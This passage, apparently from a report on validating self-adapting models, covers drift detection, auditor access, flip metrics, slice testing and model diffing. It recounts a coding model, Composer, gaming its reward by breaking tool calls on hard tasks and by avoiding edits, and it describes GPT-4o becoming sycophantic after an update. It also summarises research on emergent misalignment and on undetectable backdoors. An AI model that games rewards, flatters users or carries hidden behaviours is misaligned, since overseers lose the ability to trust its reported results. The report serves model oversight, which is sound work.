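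A validator who can read the probability of every token can avoid much of this work. The probability of a particular response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a response's three tokens have probabilities of 10%, 1% and 1%, the model gives it once in 100,000 tries, and the validator can work that out from a single run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions log probabilities as a way to reduce random variation in test results.

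This calculation does not strictly require the weights. But services that return log probabilities give them only for the most likely tokens, and a rare response will often include a less likely one. The method is also less practical for a harmful answer that the model could word in thousands of ways, because the validator would have to add up the probabilities of every wording.

### The detection-limit theorem

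Nagaraj's Theorem 13.3 is about the precision of tests. Let δ be the smallest behavioural divergence that a test can distinguish from noise. According to the theorem, for any δ above zero, some changes to the weights produce a divergence no greater than δ on the test inputs, so the test misses them. Nagaraj writes ε*(δ) for the length of the largest such change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight.

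The proof depends on continuity. A model's output probabilities vary smoothly with its weights and never reach exactly zero, so the divergence between the old and new versions also varies smoothly. The divergence is zero when the weights do not change, so it stays below δ for every sufficiently small change, in any direction. For example, if δ is 0.001 nats and the reference set is a single question that the old version approves 90% of the time, the test would miss a fall to about 88.6%.

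The proof is sound, but the result is weak. It applies to any instrument of limited precision, such as a bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms and so misses a gain of ten grams. Nagaraj acknowledges giving no formula for the size of the undetected changes, which could be far too small to matter.

The definition of ε* has a more serious problem, which he does not mention. Adding the same number to every logit leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged, so logits of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. Adding the same vector to every token's final-layer weights shifts all the logits equally on every input. The vector can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit on the size of an undetectable change, and ε* is infinite for every δ.

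Nagaraj identifies these directions and notes that they don't affect behaviour, but he still treats ε* as a finite limit on hidden drift. He suggests deciding how often to inspect the weights by dividing an assumed rate of hidden drift by ε*, but with ε* infinite, this would mean never inspecting them.

A more useful quantity is the length below which a test misses every change, which is finite unless the test detects no changes at all. In one of Nagaraj's simulations, with a threshold of 0.001 nats, the test missed all 20 changes of length 0.01 in randomly chosen directions and detected all 20 of length 0.05. The limit for those directions was therefore between 0.01 and 0.05, but it would be different for another model or reference set.

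Chauvin and colleagues provide the missing relationship between the size of a change and the effort needed to detect it. Their theory concerns the best possible test of a small change, using n one-token answers to a single prompt. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, it gives:

smallest detectable length ≈ 2.5 ⁄ (√n × sensitivity)

Sensitivity here means how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in the weights in a given direction, relative to the random variation between answers. Detecting a change half as large in the same direction takes four times as many answers. If the sensitivity is zero, no number of answers is enough to detect the change.

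Tests are more sensitive when they use tied prompts and a low temperature, as in B3IT. In the earlier example, where an update moves two tied logits apart by 0.01, detection takes about 250,000 answers at a temperature of 1 but only about 25 at a temperature of 0.01. These figures are for the theoretical best test, which is tailored to the exact change, so practical tests need more answers.

So a validator can keep lowering the detection limit for the inputs they test. But Theorem 13.3 does not address how far behaviour on other inputs can change while the test result stays below δ, which is what the validator would most like to know.

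### What a comparison of weights shows

A validator who has the files for both versions can tell at once whether any weight has changed. If none has, the two models will behave identically on every input, including untested ones, apart from differences in software, settings and rounding. No output test can guarantee this. But a self-adapting model's files will almost always differ, and the size of the difference does not reliably show whether it matters.

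In Nagaraj's Study A1, changes of equal length had different effects on his small model depending on whether they ran along the gradient of the loss or at right angles to it.

| Length of the change | Divergence, at right angles to the gradient | Divergence, along the gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 | 2.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 | 2.33 |
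| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 | 2.39 |

Nagaraj cautions that the ratio depends on the set-up, but he later writes that changes of equal length can differ in effect by an order of magnitude. The study does not show a difference that large, and the gap is modest. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so a change about 1.5 times as long in the less sensitive direction would have had the same effect.

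The evidence is stronger at the extremes. A weight change that shifts all the logits equally can be very large and have no effect, but in the MIT experiment described earlier, editing a tiny fraction of a model's weights greatly raised its maths score.

The weights are more useful for running the model. A validator can compare both versions on as many inputs as their computing budget allows, at any temperature, without the provider filtering the answers or recognising the test questions. They can also search outside the reference set for inputs on which the versions disagree. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors use gradients to find inputs that make a model fail, adjusting an input step by step in the direction that makes failure more likely. A validator could use the same method to increase the divergence between two versions.

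Such searches work best on images, because a program can adjust pixels slightly but can only replace words or tokens whole. For language models, researchers use gradients to suggest which tokens to replace, or they alter the numbers inside the model instead of the text. A validator with the weights can also compare the two versions' internal features, or fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that earlier training suppressed comes back.

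But a search may miss disagreements that exist, and Casper and colleagues call thorough analysis of large networks an open challenge. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can give a model a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find. They also proved that, in certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor can be hidden even from someone who inspects the weights.

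### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish output-only access from "grey-box" access, which includes some internal information such as log probabilities, and "white-box" access to everything inside the model. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and the developer's own test results. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny than outputs alone. The training data could be especially valuable for a self-adapting model, because they show what it has been learning from and therefore which behaviours to test.

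*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more limited case that an audit needs at least output-only access, and it leaves open when auditors need more. Output-only access works with any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The last point matters for validation because customers use a whole service, including filters and a system prompt that are not in the weights.

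In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much auditors benefit from more access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three auditing tasks, and varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

In the first task, the probe estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes. This is expected, because a difference between averages is a property of the outputs. The same presumably applies to a refusal rate, so a validator measuring one would gain more from extra prompts than from the weights.

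Access mattered more when the probe had to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input. A probe that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Its score, the chance of ranking a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, rose by 8 percentage points on average when it could also see the logit. It rose by another 6 points with the hidden layer nearest the output, and 5 more with the one nearest the input. (A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the model's computation.)

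The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. With access to 3,000 replies but no hidden layers, the probe scored 90%. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 92% from 100 replies and 98% from 3,000. Further layers added little on average. However, probes that scored 99% on the type of lie they had trained on averaged 67% on new types, and for some types more access made the results worse.

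None of these tasks compares two versions of one model, so the results bear only indirectly on drift. They do suggest that validators should not assume a probe trained on the validated version will work on later versions, whose internal numbers will have changed. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could see only outputs did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the game does not show how much the weights contributed.

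### Objections and partial access

Developers have several reasons to refuse. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator can work out details of a model's design from log probabilities alone, and one who can fine-tune the model may learn how to get around its safeguards. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals.

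*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links competition between firms to growing secrecy about data and model designs, which makes output-only methods more attractive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited". Such access does risk leaks, but Casper and colleagues point out that developers' own employees may pose a greater risk, since rival firms regularly try to recruit them.

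They propose ways for an auditor to use the weights without taking a copy. The auditor can send programs to run on the developer's servers, perhaps after testing them on a mock version of the model. The developer would need to check these programs, because some results could let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

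A validator could probably compare two versions without having the weights, by remotely running programs that return token probabilities, divergences and search results. This would also avoid sending a full copy of every release. The validator would still have to confirm that the programs ran on the right versions, for example by including a step that hashes the weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to define the term, from output-only access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update. But a self-adapting model's minor updates can add up, so the level should depend on how much the model may differ from the validated version.

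Time also limits what evaluators can test. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Composer's loop could produce 33 releases in a week. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a version after newer ones replace it, and a validator of a self-adapting model would need that access in any case.

The largest AI companies have begun to offer outside assessors more access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had already argued for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, because tests of the final checkpoint miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo does this work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its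 argument applies well to a model that has no final checkpoint.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and that Transluce can examine only models OpenAI has approved in advance.

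Terms like Transluce's would be a particular problem for a validator of a self-adapting model, because the provider could leave out the versions that had drifted most. As a paying customer, a bank may be able to negotiate a contract that lets its validator choose which released versions to examine.

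## How a score can stay level while behaviour changes

A validator who can run every released version still has to decide what to measure. Nagaraj's third difficulty concerns aggregate metrics, scores averaged over many inputs, such as the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. Such a score can stay level because new successes offset new mistakes, because the model gets worse on only a small part of the test, or because the test leaves out the behaviour that changed. Researchers have documented all three, but mostly in models that somebody deliberately altered once. There is much less evidence from models that keep learning in use.

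### Gains that cancel losses

Suppose the validated version of a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After an update, the model gets 50 of those 900 wrong, but it also gets right 50 of the 100 it used to get wrong. Its score is still 90%, although the result has changed for 100 questions. If each question were a loan application with a known right decision, 50 applicants who would have been treated correctly before the update would now get the wrong decision, while 50 other applicants would benefit.

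Researchers call an answer's change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, a flip. The measure comes from work on compression, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Firms had justified compression by showing that accuracy barely fell. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six compression schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept eight bits per weight, caused almost no flips. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20–40% to the count on multiple-choice tests.

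Gains and losses nearly balance, which is surprising because a disturbance can turn a right answer into any of several wrong ones but can correct a wrong answer only by changing it to the single right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, the average margin on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Answers with smaller margins are easier to change, so one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones.

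If such a model had 600 of 1,000 questions right, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. About a third of those 53 would become right by chance, and the actual share is usually somewhat higher. If the share is 40%, the model gains 21 right answers, so its score falls by 0.9 percentage points while 51 answers switch between right and wrong.

The score stays level only if each loss is matched by a gain, and gains can come only from questions the model used to get wrong. At 90% accuracy, at most 20% of results can change without moving the score, and at 99% accuracy at most 2%. Exact balance is also less likely at high accuracy. In the example with 900 right answers, the update corrected half of the wrong answers and made under 6% of the right ones wrong, so the first rate was nine times the second. In Dutta and colleagues' MMLU results, wrong answers changed at most about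 five times as often as right ones, and not all of the changed answers became correct.

Cancellation is therefore mainly a problem on hard tests, where flips are also most common. Two compression schemes flipped 12–30% of answers on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but only 2–4% on an easier set of trivia questions.

### How often averages hide flips

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models still differed on individual questions. The most extreme case was a 198-question test in which 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely on small tests, and that the collection contains only what people chose to publish.

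Compression is an imperfect guide to learning because it disturbs the weights more or less at random, while further training pushes them in a direction set by the data and is supposed to bring more gains than losses. Comparisons between successive versions of a model come closer to what a validator would face. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared such versions of models with 7–8 billion weights, using repeated answers to separate lasting changes from chance ones. Results changed reliably on 21% of questions after a minor update to a Llama model and on 28% between one generation of Qwen and the next. These changes included many gains and many losses.

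*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found the same pattern in a commercial model. From version 5.4 to 5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three tests, but the model got reliably worse on 6.0% of the questions in a hard maths test and 8.3% of those in IFBench, a test of following instructions. For a firm that relied on one of those instructions, the update would have made the model worse. The next update, to a version called Sol, lowered the average on both of these tests, although the model improved on 9.0% of the maths questions and 6.7% of the IFBench ones.

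The table compares the change in the average with the share of results that changed. Singh's first two rows give medians. The last row counts only changes that were reliable across repeated answers.

| What changed | Change in average score | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers compressed models, mostly from 2023 (Singh) | 2.6 points | 13.7% |
| One vendor compressed newer models (Singh) | 0.9 points | 4.8% |
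| Two 4-bit copies of one model, on GSM8K (Singh) | 0.6 points | 17.7% |
| Commercial model from 5.4 to Sol, on IFBench (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*) | 2.0 points | 24.0% |

Newer compression methods disturb models about a third as much as older ones, but in both of Singh's groups about five times as many results changed as the average suggested. The third row is the most extreme of his eight comparisons. In five of the eight, changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression reversed which copy scored higher.

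Flips also make a level average harder to prove. For a test that asks both versions the same questions, Singh gives the number needed to show that their scores differ by less than m:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of results that flip ⁄ m²

This calculation assumes a true difference of zero, a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model and an 80% chance of rightly passing it. For the two 4-bit copies and a margin of two points, it requires about 2,730 questions, but the test had 1,000. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none in which a negligible difference had been defined in advance. A validator who met the requirement would have shown only that the average was level, and hundreds of answers could still have flipped.

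### What a flip does and does not mean

A flip is a change in the most probable answer, so whether one occurs on a single question may not reflect the size of the behavioural divergence. If the probabilities of two answers go from 51/49 to 49/51, the most probable answer changes, although the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If they go from 90/10 to 60/40, the most probable answer stays the same, although the divergence is 0.226 nats, nearly 300 times as large.

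Over a whole test, the two measures mostly agree. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between them on MMLU. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured 802 compressed or disturbed configurations and found a relationship that held in two pre-registered tests, except on computer code for two new models. For most reference sets, a validator can therefore use divergence figures to estimate roughly how many decisions have changed. The exception for code matters here because Composer is a coding model.

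Some flips occur even when the weights stay the same. A model that gets a question right half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, so 100 such questions produce about 50 flips without any update. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the serving software or changing the batch. A validator could find this baseline by comparing repeated runs of the validated version. Repeating each question is also worthwhile, since in *Beyond the Mean* a test that used every question once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

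The scoring program also has to stay fixed. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final number from a model's solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for the same solutions.

Whether flips matter depends on how the model is used. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough if the real task closely resembles the benchmark. But when they tested compressed models on two-turn conversations, those with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, despite having about the same multiple-choice accuracy. In lending, a flip can matter in itself, because a bank may have to explain why two similar applicants got different decisions.

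Some changes in behaviour do, however, affect the average score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models that mark essays, and predicted before the experiment that updates would make the marking harsher or more lenient without affecting a standard measure of agreement between markers. Severity changed in all five comparisons, but the prediction failed because agreement also clearly changed in four of them, and the fifth was inconclusive. Tracking that one average would usually have been enough to detect a change. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes in its software may have contributed.

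### Damage in one small part of the test

An average can also hide damage when nothing else improves. The 1,000 questions could be divided by subject or user group into 100 slices of ten. If accuracy in one slice drops from 90% to 40% and nothing else changes, the model gets five more questions wrong and its overall score goes from 90% to 89.5%. People who use the model only for questions like those now get six wrong answers in ten instead of one.

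Chance alone can move the score by more than half a point. With 1,000 questions and 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points either way. Reliably detecting a half-point fall by comparing average scores would take about 58,000 questions per version, by the formula used earlier for refusal rates.

Comparing answers question by question helps, but not quite enough in this case. Five answers have become wrong and none has become right. If flips in both directions were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is just above the usual 5% significance threshold. In practice, the update would probably also flip dozens of answers in other slices, making these five hard to notice.

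The clearest measurements of concentrated damage come from image generators. A July 2026 paper on DriftScope, a tool that searches for the words whose images differ most between two versions of a generator, reports tests of models that had been adapted once, either to add a concept, such as a particular dog, or to erase one, such as nudity. Developers usually check only whether the intended concept was added or erased.

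The researchers gave the same 10,000 prompts to the original model and its adapted version. Each pair of images started from the same random noise, so differences within a pair came from the change in weights. A sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a network's internal numbers into separate concepts, measured how strongly each concept appeared before and after adaptation. The researchers converted each concept's average change into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no change. When they compared the original model with itself, using different random noise, nearly all the scores were close to 0.5. In most of the adapted models, many concepts scored near 0 or 1, including ones unrelated to the adaptation.

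A model can change how often it draws a concept without becoming worse at drawing it. To test this, the researchers had each model draw 240 images of every class in a standard recognition test, and averaged the images' numerical representations into one prototype per class. They then assigned each real test image to the class with the nearest prototype. If the adapted model draws ships badly, its ship prototype is poor and real ships are assigned to the wrong class.

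The researchers compared these class-by-class results with two common image-quality scores:

- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, passes all the images through a recognition network and compares the mean and spread of the resulting features between two sets of images.
- KID, the kernel inception distance, compares the same kind of features by maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Gao and colleagues used for text.

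Both summarise a whole set of images in one number, which is close to zero when the two sets are alike. FID includes the square of the distance between the two means, which makes it especially insensitive to damage concentrated in a few images. If every image shifted by 10 units in one feature, the change in the mean would add 100 to FID. If only one image in 100 shifted that far, the mean would move by 0.1 and add 0.01.

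SPM, a method that erases a concept with a small adapter, left FID at 3.6 and KID at 0.00002, but accuracy on the worst-affected class of CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of animals and vehicles, fell by 18.9 points. The image scores were much higher for EraseDiff, another erasing method, with an FID of 322 and a KID of 0.377, but that model was nearly unusable and accuracy on its worst-affected class had fallen by 91.9 points.

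The SPM result is good evidence, with some reservations, that a quality score can fail to show a serious loss. The comparison under different random noise covers the concept scores but not the class accuracies. Picking the worst of ten classes also exaggerates chance variation, though a drop of 18.9 points is probably too large for chance alone. Mean accuracy would have shown some of the loss, falling by 1.9 points even if the other nine classes had not changed. FID and KID did not show it partly because they measure something other than recognition.

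The evidence is weaker for DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model a new concept. The researchers adapted an older Stable Diffusion model to ten concepts in turn. On a test with 102 kinds of flower, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2. This spread is between the ten adapted models, so it shows that some adaptations did much more harm than others. It is less direct evidence of severe damage to a few classes, which is how the researchers interpret it.

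These were all single, deliberate adaptations of image models, so they show that changing the weights can cause such harm, but not how often learning in use does. Similar harm seems plausible in language models. SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages declined as it learned new ones, and in *Beyond the Mean* performance improved in some subject areas and worsened in others. Those areas differed between Llama and Qwen, so a validator could not have learned from one model which areas to watch in the other.

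*Assessing Open-world Forgetting* (2024), an earlier study of customised image models, explains why such losses are hard to anticipate. Researchers traditionally checked for forgetting by retesting a model on a fixed list of tasks it had already learned, but a general model has learned too much for anyone to list it all.

### Behaviour that nobody measured

A behaviour that no test covers can change completely without affecting any score. The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

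OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's checks before release. Its test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and other areas generally gave good results. Its safety testing mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some staff who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

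OpenAI monitored how people used the model and had recognised the problem by Sunday, two days after the rollout ended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A loop like Composer's, with a release every five hours, could have produced about 19 more versions in the four days between the start of the rollout and the start of the rollback.

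The likely cause is relevant to self-adapting models because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users can prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Its live trials also used these ratings to measure success, so a model trained partly to please users was likely to do well in those trials.

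OpenAI was candid about the case but gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. GPT-4o also did not adapt itself, since staff assembled and approved each update. The case is discouraging for faster update loops, because the only warning before launch came from people who had spent time with the model.

Cursor's model Composer learned continuously while in use. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call, which is a request in an exact format. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for a broken call and learned to produce one on tasks it was likely to fail.

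If broken tool calls are left out of the data, a model can raise its recorded success rate by breaking calls on hard tasks. For example, if 70 of 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and 30 are hard, with a 20% success rate, the model completes 63 easy tasks and 6 hard ones, or 69% in all. If it breaks the tool call on every hard task, only the easy tasks remain in the data, and the recorded success rate rises to 90% even though the model now completes only 63 tasks. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the fault.

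The other exploit was harder to tell apart from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. A good assistant asks when a request is unclear, so no single question would have looked like a fault. The exploit was visible in the share of interactions with an edit, which would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor's team noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. The team does not report whether the tests before each release had missed either exploit.

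Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits harder to sustain, because users who want working code will not tolerate them, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is reasonable for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing, but GPT-4o's users initially seemed to like the flattery that OpenAI later withdrew. User feedback probably protects better against failures that users can see and dislike than against flattery or insecure code that appears to work.

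### When narrow training has broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example by praising the idea of AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Misalignment that spreads beyond the training task in this way is called emergent misalignment.

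A test of whether the fine-tuning had worked would have looked only at the code and missed the wider change, which the researchers found by asking the model about other subjects. Their control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered. When the user in the training data requested insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers. In another variant, the misalignment was a backdoor that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

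Turner and colleagues later reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller open models, using bad medical advice as one of the training sets. Researchers mainly disagree about how far such experiments apply to ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* examined models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including some with emergent misalignment. The models' activations showed unusually obvious signs of what they had been trained on, and mixing ordinary text into the training data was enough to remove these signs. The paper therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may not realistically represent models with broader training.

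These experiments are closer to a model that keeps adapting to one firm's contracts or code than to a product like Composer, which learns from a wide mixture of requests, although the firm's data would rarely be as uniformly bad. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that even harmless adaptation, such as tuning an agent to a company's own code, can bring back unsafe actions while the agent's usefulness stays level or improves. If so, a validator should repeat the safety tests even after an update that was only meant to teach the model a firm's coding style.

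## Finding the changes that averages conceal

A validator can look for changes that an average hides by comparing individual answers, scoring small groups of prompts separately and checking for side effects that nobody predicted. These methods need only the model's outputs. A validator who has the weights of both versions can also search inside the model for what changed.

### Comparing answers one by one

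The simplest method is to send the same questions to the validated version and the current one and list every answer that flips between right and wrong. The list is usually more informative than the count because it shows which subjects are affected. An accounting firm might tolerate fifty new errors scattered across a test, but it would worry if all fifty were about tax law.

Even if the validator repeats each question, some differences will be due to chance. Suppose the validated version gets a question right in 18 of 20 tries and the current one in 9 of 20. For a single question chosen in advance, this would be good evidence of a change, since chance produces a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time. But in a test of 1,000 questions, up to six could show such a gap even if the model had not changed. The validator should therefore repeat the questions with large gaps and count only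 the new answers.

### Testing a thousand slices

Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose a validator sorts prompts into 1,000 slices by subject, language and type of user, and tests each slice for a change at the usual 5% level. If nothing has changed, about 50 tests will still flag a change. A real loss in one slice would be hard to pick out among these false alarms.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each slice then has to pass a test at 0.005%, and the chance of even one false alarm among the 1,000 is at most 5%. The stricter level requires more prompts. By the formula used earlier for refusal rates, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one slice takes:

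n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) ⁄ 0.01 ≈ 196 without correction

n = (4.06 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) ⁄ 0.01 ≈ 600 with correction

A firm that releases a new version every five hours would run these 1,000 tests 1,752 times a year, so the validator may want to correct for multiple testing across the whole year.

| Correction | Level for each slice | Prompts per slice and version | False alarms in a year if nothing changes |
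|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 196 | 87,600 |
| For the slices in one release | 0.005% | 600 | 88 |
| For every slice in every release | 0.000003% | 1,020 | 0.05 |

With 600 prompts in each slice, every release needs 600,000 answers. At the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, generating them would cost about $1,100 per release, or $1.9 million a year, excluding the cost of judging whether they are right. Many slices will also have fewer than 600 suitable prompts.

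After correction, a slice may have too few questions for any change to be statistically significant. In the earlier example of 100 slices with ten questions each, the corrected significance level is 0.05%. Even if all ten answers in a slice went from right to wrong, the p-value would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%, which is too high to count as significant.

Other ways of controlling false alarms need fewer prompts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, instead of trying to prevent them all. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 5% × i ⁄ 1,000. If 50 slices were damaged and the test found about 40 of them, the effective level would be about 0.2%, and about 390 prompts per slice would be enough. Alternatively, the validator can screen all the slices at 5% and retest only the flagged ones on fresh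 prompts at 0.1%. If few slices have changed, this takes roughly 290,000 prompts per version and has about the same power as a single round of 600,000.

### Looking for changes nobody expected

A validator can only score slices and behaviours that somebody has thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) describes a way to find others, in which one language model proposes differences between two versions of a model and another tests them. Both versions answer the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, the first language model reads about 20 answers from each version and describes how the versions differ. The second receives this description and new, unlabelled answers, and scores how well each answer fits one version or the other. The description counts as validated if these scores separate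 the versions better than chance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

In one trial, researchers used a prompt to give a model one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism, then looked for the persona using only prompts about other subjects. In every run, at least one group of these prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. This share ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when told to. However, the personas were set by a prompt, and a change made by fine-tuning may be less obvious.

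Pope and colleagues also tested real changes to weights, making ten small factual edits to a Llama model. One edit changed the city where a German theatre director had lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model's scores barely changed on a standard personality test that records only "yes" or "no". But in longer answers, the edited model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception.

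The differences found depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In a Llama model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, 135 groups of personality prompts revealed no validated difference. Prompts to complete sentences from Wikipedia revealed about ten, most of them a shift towards vaguer or less accurate answers.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, using two methods that need only the models' outputs. Both methods found a planted tendency to give risky financial advice, but neither found a planted assumption that the user was female, because the model never expressed it in its answers to those prompts. The methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen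 from 0.7% to 13.9%.

### How DriftScope searches for damaged concepts

With both sets of weights, a program can search for the changes itself, as DriftScope does for image generators. Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, base the search on cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word in a prompt influences each area of the picture. The search works as follows:

1. The validator supplies a template such as "A photo of a ___". A language model trained to predict missing words gives every word a probability of filling the blank. A set of adjustable numbers in front of the template influences these probabilities.
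2. The program chooses a word by a method that treats the choice as a smooth mixture of words, so that it can calculate gradients. A fixed table converts the word into the image generator's vocabulary.
3. Both versions start to draw the prompt from the same random noise. They stop after four steps, which are enough to settle the broad content of the picture.
4. The program subtracts one version's attention maps from the other's and adds up the absolute differences. If a map had two areas, with values of 0.7 and 0.3 in the old version and 0.4 and 0.6 in the new one, the difference would be 0.6. The program averages the total over several samples of noise.
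5. Gradients through both versions show how to change the adjustable numbers so that the total increases. The program makes a small change and repeats the process, leaving the weights of both versions alone.

Each search ends with a word and a drift score. Laria and colleagues ran 100 searches on each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. Running the search in reverse finds the words on which the versions differ least.

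Some of the results would be hard to guess. Erasing the concept of garbage affected "truck" and "bus", and teaching a model to draw a particular dog affected "bible", "dragon" and "devil".

The researchers checked the rankings by generating 100 images per word from each version. The table shows the similarity between the two versions' images (1 means identical) and the changed model's scores on Q-Eval, an automatic rating of image quality and fit to the prompt.

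| Adaptation | Similarity, high-drift words | Similarity, low-drift words | Q-Eval, high-drift words | Q-Eval, low-drift words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM (erasing) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ESD (erasing) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Scissorhands (erasing) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
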